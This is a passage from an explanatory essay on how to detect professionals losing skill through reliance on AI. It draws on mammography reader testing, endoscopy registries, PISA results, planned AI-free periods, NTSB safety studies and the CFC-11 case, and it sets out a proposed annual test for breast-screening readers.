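| Planned period without AI | Whether an organisation can still do the work | As often as the organisation schedules one | The organisation itself | Small declines |
| Safety study | A pattern across many organisations | When investigators choose to open one | Regulators | Anything nobody has recorded |

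### Testing professionals without AI

Britain already does something close to this for readers, the specialists who examine mammograms (X-ray images) in the National Health Service's breast screening programme and decide which women need more tests. According to HealthManagement's *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a scheme called PERFORMS assesses these readers every year on difficult cases. Each test has 60 cases, according to ecancer's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms*.

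Researchers have used PERFORMS to judge AI, comparing two versions of a commercial system with more than 1,200 human readers. The scheme may also be the closest thing in 2026 to routine measurement of a profession's unaided skill. Readers take the test without AI, the examiners know the right answers, and the scheme began long before AI reached the clinic. However, it was not designed to find out whether readers are losing skill because of AI.

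Other countries could copy it. Michalopoulou, Gilbert and Chen used the same software to give 40 cases to screening-trial readers in several countries. They also cite a 2023 survey that found checks on readers' performance vary widely across Europe.

Most medical specialties would have to start with less. Natali and colleagues grouped doctors' worries about deskilling under the headings of PACES, a practical exam for trainee physicians in the UK that tests skills such as examining patients and talking to them. Doctors pass it once, but giving it again to a random sample of working doctors would show whether those skills last. However, Natali and colleagues warn that the abilities most at risk, such as tacit knowledge and dealing with people, are the hardest to quantify.

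A yearly test can cover the first and last steps of the corrective loop. It can detect a loss of skill, and the next year's results show whether the remedy worked, which the Dutch firms in Drupsteen's survey rarely checked. The test doesn't identify the cause of the loss unless some of the people tested started using AI later than others.

A test may also fail to detect reduced attention. The Polish doctors may have found fewer growths because they were looking less carefully, and doctors who know they are being tested will probably look carefully. A good score therefore shows that doctors can still do the work, but not that they do it well in routine practice.

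### Registries of real cases

A registry collects the results of ordinary work. In the UK, for example, many hospitals automatically send their colonoscopy records to the National Endoscopy Database. If such a registry also recorded whether AI was on during each procedure, analysts could compare doctors' unaided results before and after AI was introduced, across many hospitals.

The comparison is misleading if doctors choose when to switch the AI off. For example, they might switch it off mainly for younger patients, who have fewer growths. The unaided detection rate would then fall even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. Choosing the AI-free days at random would solve this.

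A registry can provide data on real patients within weeks. If hospitals adopt AI at different times, the data can also help identify what caused a change in results. But most registries exist to compare hospitals or improve care in general, so an official would need to be responsible for looking for a fall in unaided results.

### Why falling test scores don't show that AI is to blame

The largest regular measurement of unaided ability is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025, more than 760,000 fifteen-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took its supervised tests. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports the lowest averages yet for OECD countries in reading, mathematics and science.

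According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46 percent of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who don't use AI for tasks such as summarising texts or drafting score about 20 points higher in science than those who do, roughly a year of schooling, but this gap alone doesn't show that AI is to blame.

The timing of the declines doesn't fit the spread of AI well, though. Reading scores peaked around 2012, and mathematics fell sharply after 2018. Nearly all students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out. Between 2015 and 2025, reading fell by 28 points, with about half of that drop coming before the 2022 tests. Mathematics fell by 22 points, about 13 of them before the 2022 tests. Science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots spread through schools. AI may have contributed to the recent falls in reading and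 mathematics, but something else had already started them.

In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, Schleicher, the OECD's education director, lists other possible reasons for falling scores, including more screen time, less reading for pleasure, rising absence from school and changed attitudes since the pandemic. He says the data do not show why scores are falling. School closures don't simply explain the fall either, because the OECD found no straightforward link between how long schools stayed shut and how reading scores changed afterwards.

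The gap between AI users and non-users is weak evidence too. Students may turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. The students also reported their own AI use, and nobody tested them before they started using AI. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that among those who use AI "to help me learn", moderate users score slightly higher than rare or heavy users. Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* concludes that PISA can't establish how technology affects results.

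News reports don't always make this distinction. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) wrote that PISA had found AI led to lower scores, then quoted the OECD's own warning that the figures "do not necessarily imply a negative impact".

PISA is still a useful signal. Students did especially badly on tasks that involve evaluating information and combining sources, which people also need to do when they check an AI's answer. The share of "hasty readers", who answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled to 9 percent between 2018 and 2025. To test whether AI is responsible, researchers could follow the same students over time or compare schools that adopted AI at different times.

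PISA is slow, however. The first results of the 2025 tests appeared in September 2026, and the OECD (2026) plans to publish more in April and May 2027. The next tests, in 2029, will include a new assessment of media and AI literacy, which is about using AI well rather than managing without it.

PISA also leaves out some fifteen-year-olds. The OECD estimates that 20 percent of fifteen-year-old students in its member countries perform poorly in all three subjects. Schleicher puts the share at 29 percent of all fifteen-year-olds, because he includes those PISA doesn't cover.

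The OECD runs a similar survey of adults about once a decade. The latest round tested some 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Chatbots were only just arriving then, so the results are a valuable baseline. But a sample of 5,000 adults in one country would include perhaps two or three dozen doctors, and the survey doesn't test their ability to diagnose. A survey every ten years could also come too late for a profession like the one in the worked example, which had to notice its loss by year 8.

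Some countries act on poor results, though none has to. In December 2001, the first PISA results showed Germany below the OECD average, when many Germans had thought their schools were among the best. The "PISA shock" helped persuade the German states to agree on national education standards and regular testing. Germany's reading score rose from 484 in 2000 to 508 in 2012, but fell back to 480 by 2022. Nobody can be sure how much the reforms contributed to the rise. But publishing the ranking drew public attention to a slow problem at a particular moment, as a focal event would have.

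### Switching the AI off on purpose

An organisation can also create its own outage. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how Google did this with Chubby, an internal service that failed so rarely that other teams wrote programs that could not run without it. Google began to shut Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when it had been too reliable, which exposed these programs before a real failure did. A department could similarly work without AI for a day and record what it could not do.

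Planned interruptions also give people practice. Park and colleagues simulated this in their model of skill and delegation. With an AI that was more capable than its users and never failed, average human capability ended at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ended at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high. They also simulated a rule that people must do 20 percent of their tasks without AI. Capability ended at 0.305 with the rule, 92 percent higher than the 0.159 without it.

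These figures come from a model, and they sound better than they are. The simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8, so even those who practised a fifth of the time lost more than 60 percent of it. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level a resilient society needs, and of the rules they tried, only practising 40 percent of the time reached it. When the AI failed a fifth of the time, capability ended between 1.2 and 11 times as high as with an AI that never failed, depending on the model's assumptions.

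In the model, a failure builds skill only by making people practice. A planned day without AI gives them about as much practice, and an employer can schedule it for a quiet day.

There is little evidence from real workplaces, and some of it is discouraging. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. They may have lost skill despite practicing far more than 20 percent of the time, or they may have been making less effort, in which case more practice might not have helped. Park and colleagues cite the FAA's advice on hand-flying as a working example of compulsory practice, but that advice was voluntary.

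Better evidence comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a skill that most health workers rarely use. In a Canadian trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned health workers to practise it on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58 percent of those who had practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 15 percent of those who had practised once a year. The sessions were short and gave immediate feedback. This suggests that how often people practise, and whether they get feedback, may matter as much as the share of work they do unaided.

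### Studies that don't need an accident

Besides investigating accidents, the NTSB conducts safety studies, which it can open without waiting for a particular crash. In 2010 it published a study of "glass cockpits", the digital displays that were replacing dials in small aircraft. The study compared the records of more than 8,000 aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. Those with the new displays had a higher rate of fatal accidents, and the board recommended better training on how the displays work and fail.

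This is close to what AI would require. In a study, investigators can examine a whole technology, draw on many organisations' records and make a recommendation to a named regulator, so a study covers the middle steps of the loop better than a test or a survey. But the glass-cockpit study still relied on counting crashes. Investigators studying doctors' unaided skill would have little to count unless someone had already been testing doctors or keeping a registry.

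They would also need legal authority. In 2023, England set up an independent body to investigate patient safety in its health service, and organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing. But under the law that created it, its job is to investigate "incidents". To cover slow skill loss, a law would have to let investigators open a study because of a trend.

### How monitoring caught a banned gas

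The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a more recent example of slow harm corrected without a disaster. Countries had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012, apparently because somebody was making it again.

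A second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the new gas to eastern China. The treaty's members took up the matter, and China increased its inspections and penalties. Measurements from the same stations that had detected the problem showed that global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level by 2019.

All five steps worked, and nobody had to wait for extra cases of skin cancer to reveal the problem. Detecting it still took more than five years, even with some of the best monitoring in the world.

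The scientists had three advantages that people studying skill usually lack. They agreed on what to measure, because a concentration of gas means the same thing in Hawaii as in Tasmania. They had records going back to the late 1970s, so they knew how fast the gas should have been disappearing. And the treaty had rules that the new production had broken, as well as regular meetings where members could raise the matter.

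Air also mixes, so a few stations can track a gas for the whole planet. Skill doesn't spread this way, so we can infer little about doctors in Naples, and nothing about accountants, from a test of doctors in Oslo.

### A design for breast-screening readers

A profession can create these advantages for itself. Breast-screening readers are a good place to start because they already have a suitable test and AI is about to change their work. Two people now read each mammogram in the UK. Double reading increases cancer detection by 6 to 15 percent, according to ecancer, but it takes many staff, so health services have a strong reason to give one of the two readings to AI. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Google's software acted as one of the readers.

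One possible design measures how well a reader decides, alone and without AI, whether a woman needs more tests. Each reader examines 60 past cases, 30 of which turned out to be cancer (both numbers are illustrative). The main score is the share of those cancers the reader catches. A second score counts the healthy women recalled, because a reader could catch every cancer by recalling everybody.

Measuring this through ordinary work would take much longer. If nine in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 45 cancers, so the half-day test includes as many as they would see in eight months. A cancer missed in ordinary work may also stay hidden for years.

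Each year, the organisers choose 400 of the 1,200 readers at random. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average for 400 readers has a standard error of 8 ÷ √400, or 0.4 points, and the difference between two years has a standard error of about 0.57. A change of more than about 1.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison works only if the organisers reuse the same cases and keep them secret, since a new set that happened to be two points harder would look like a loss of skill.

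The first skill test has to come before the AI is introduced. Screening centres then adopt the AI in random order. If scores fall first at the centres that adopted it first, the AI is the likely cause.

The programme has to act if the average is at least two points below the original baseline for two years in a row. In a country where 20,000 of the women screened each year have cancer, a two-point fall means readers working alone would miss 400 more of them. Comparing each year with the baseline rather than the year before keeps people from getting used to a gradual decline. If skill falls by half a point a year, the test has about an 80 percent chance of triggering action by year 6 and a 96 percent chance by year 7. The chance of a false alarm is well below one in a thousand.

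However, an average of all readers would hide never-skilling. If careers last 35 years, a random sample of 400 includes only about 11 people in their first year. The organisers should also test every newly qualified reader and compare each year's group with those who qualified before the AI arrived.

A university runs the test and publishes the results, so the screening programme doesn't have to report on itself. When scores cross the threshold, the programme has 90 days to say publicly what it will do, the same deadline American law sets for replies to the NTSB. If it refuses to act, the health minister has to give the reasons. One remedy would be for readers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. Half the centres, chosen at random, could start this a year before the rest, and the next test would show whether it helped.

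### Cost, safety and fear of the test

Testing 400 readers for half a day each would take 200 working days, which is about one full-time reader's year and less than a thousandth of the profession's working time. Collecting the cases and proving what each woman had would take more work. Other professions would find this harder, because a tax return or a legal argument may not have a single right answer, and experts would have to mark each one.

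Testing readers on old cases harms nobody, but a hospital would need a very good reason to switch the AI off for real patients. In the earlier invented example, a doctor found 80 percent of tumours alone and 98 percent with AI. If the hospital turned the AI off one day in five, it would find 94.4 percent overall and miss nearly three times as many tumours as it would with the AI always on.

If the doctor decides first and the AI checks afterwards, patients benefit from both. This is easy with a mammogram, which stays on the screen. During a colonoscopy, the software could run silently and alert the doctor only after they had moved past a growth. Doctors would lose some time, but they would practise making their own judgements with every patient.

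People will also prepare for a test they know is coming. Reading mammograms without AI gives them the practice they need, but preparation does harm if it teaches them habits that suit only the test. Half of the test cases show cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening, so a reader who expects cancer everywhere will score well on the first measure but recall too many healthy women at work. The organisers can check for this by comparing test scores with the later outcomes of the women those readers screened.

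The greatest danger is that people will use the results to justify punishment. Some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the monitoring software will flag them, and doctors who could lose their jobs over a bad score would have similar reasons to avoid the test. The organisers should therefore remove names before anyone else sees the results, and rely on the yearly assessment that readers already take to deal with unsafe individuals. Hospitals should also be anonymous, because a public ranking would tempt managers to excuse their weakest readers from the test. Anyone selected by lot should have to take part.

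The threshold also has to be set before the first test. Otherwise, a health service that has already cut its staff because of AI, or a company that sells the software, would have an incentive to argue that a two-point fall is too small to matter.
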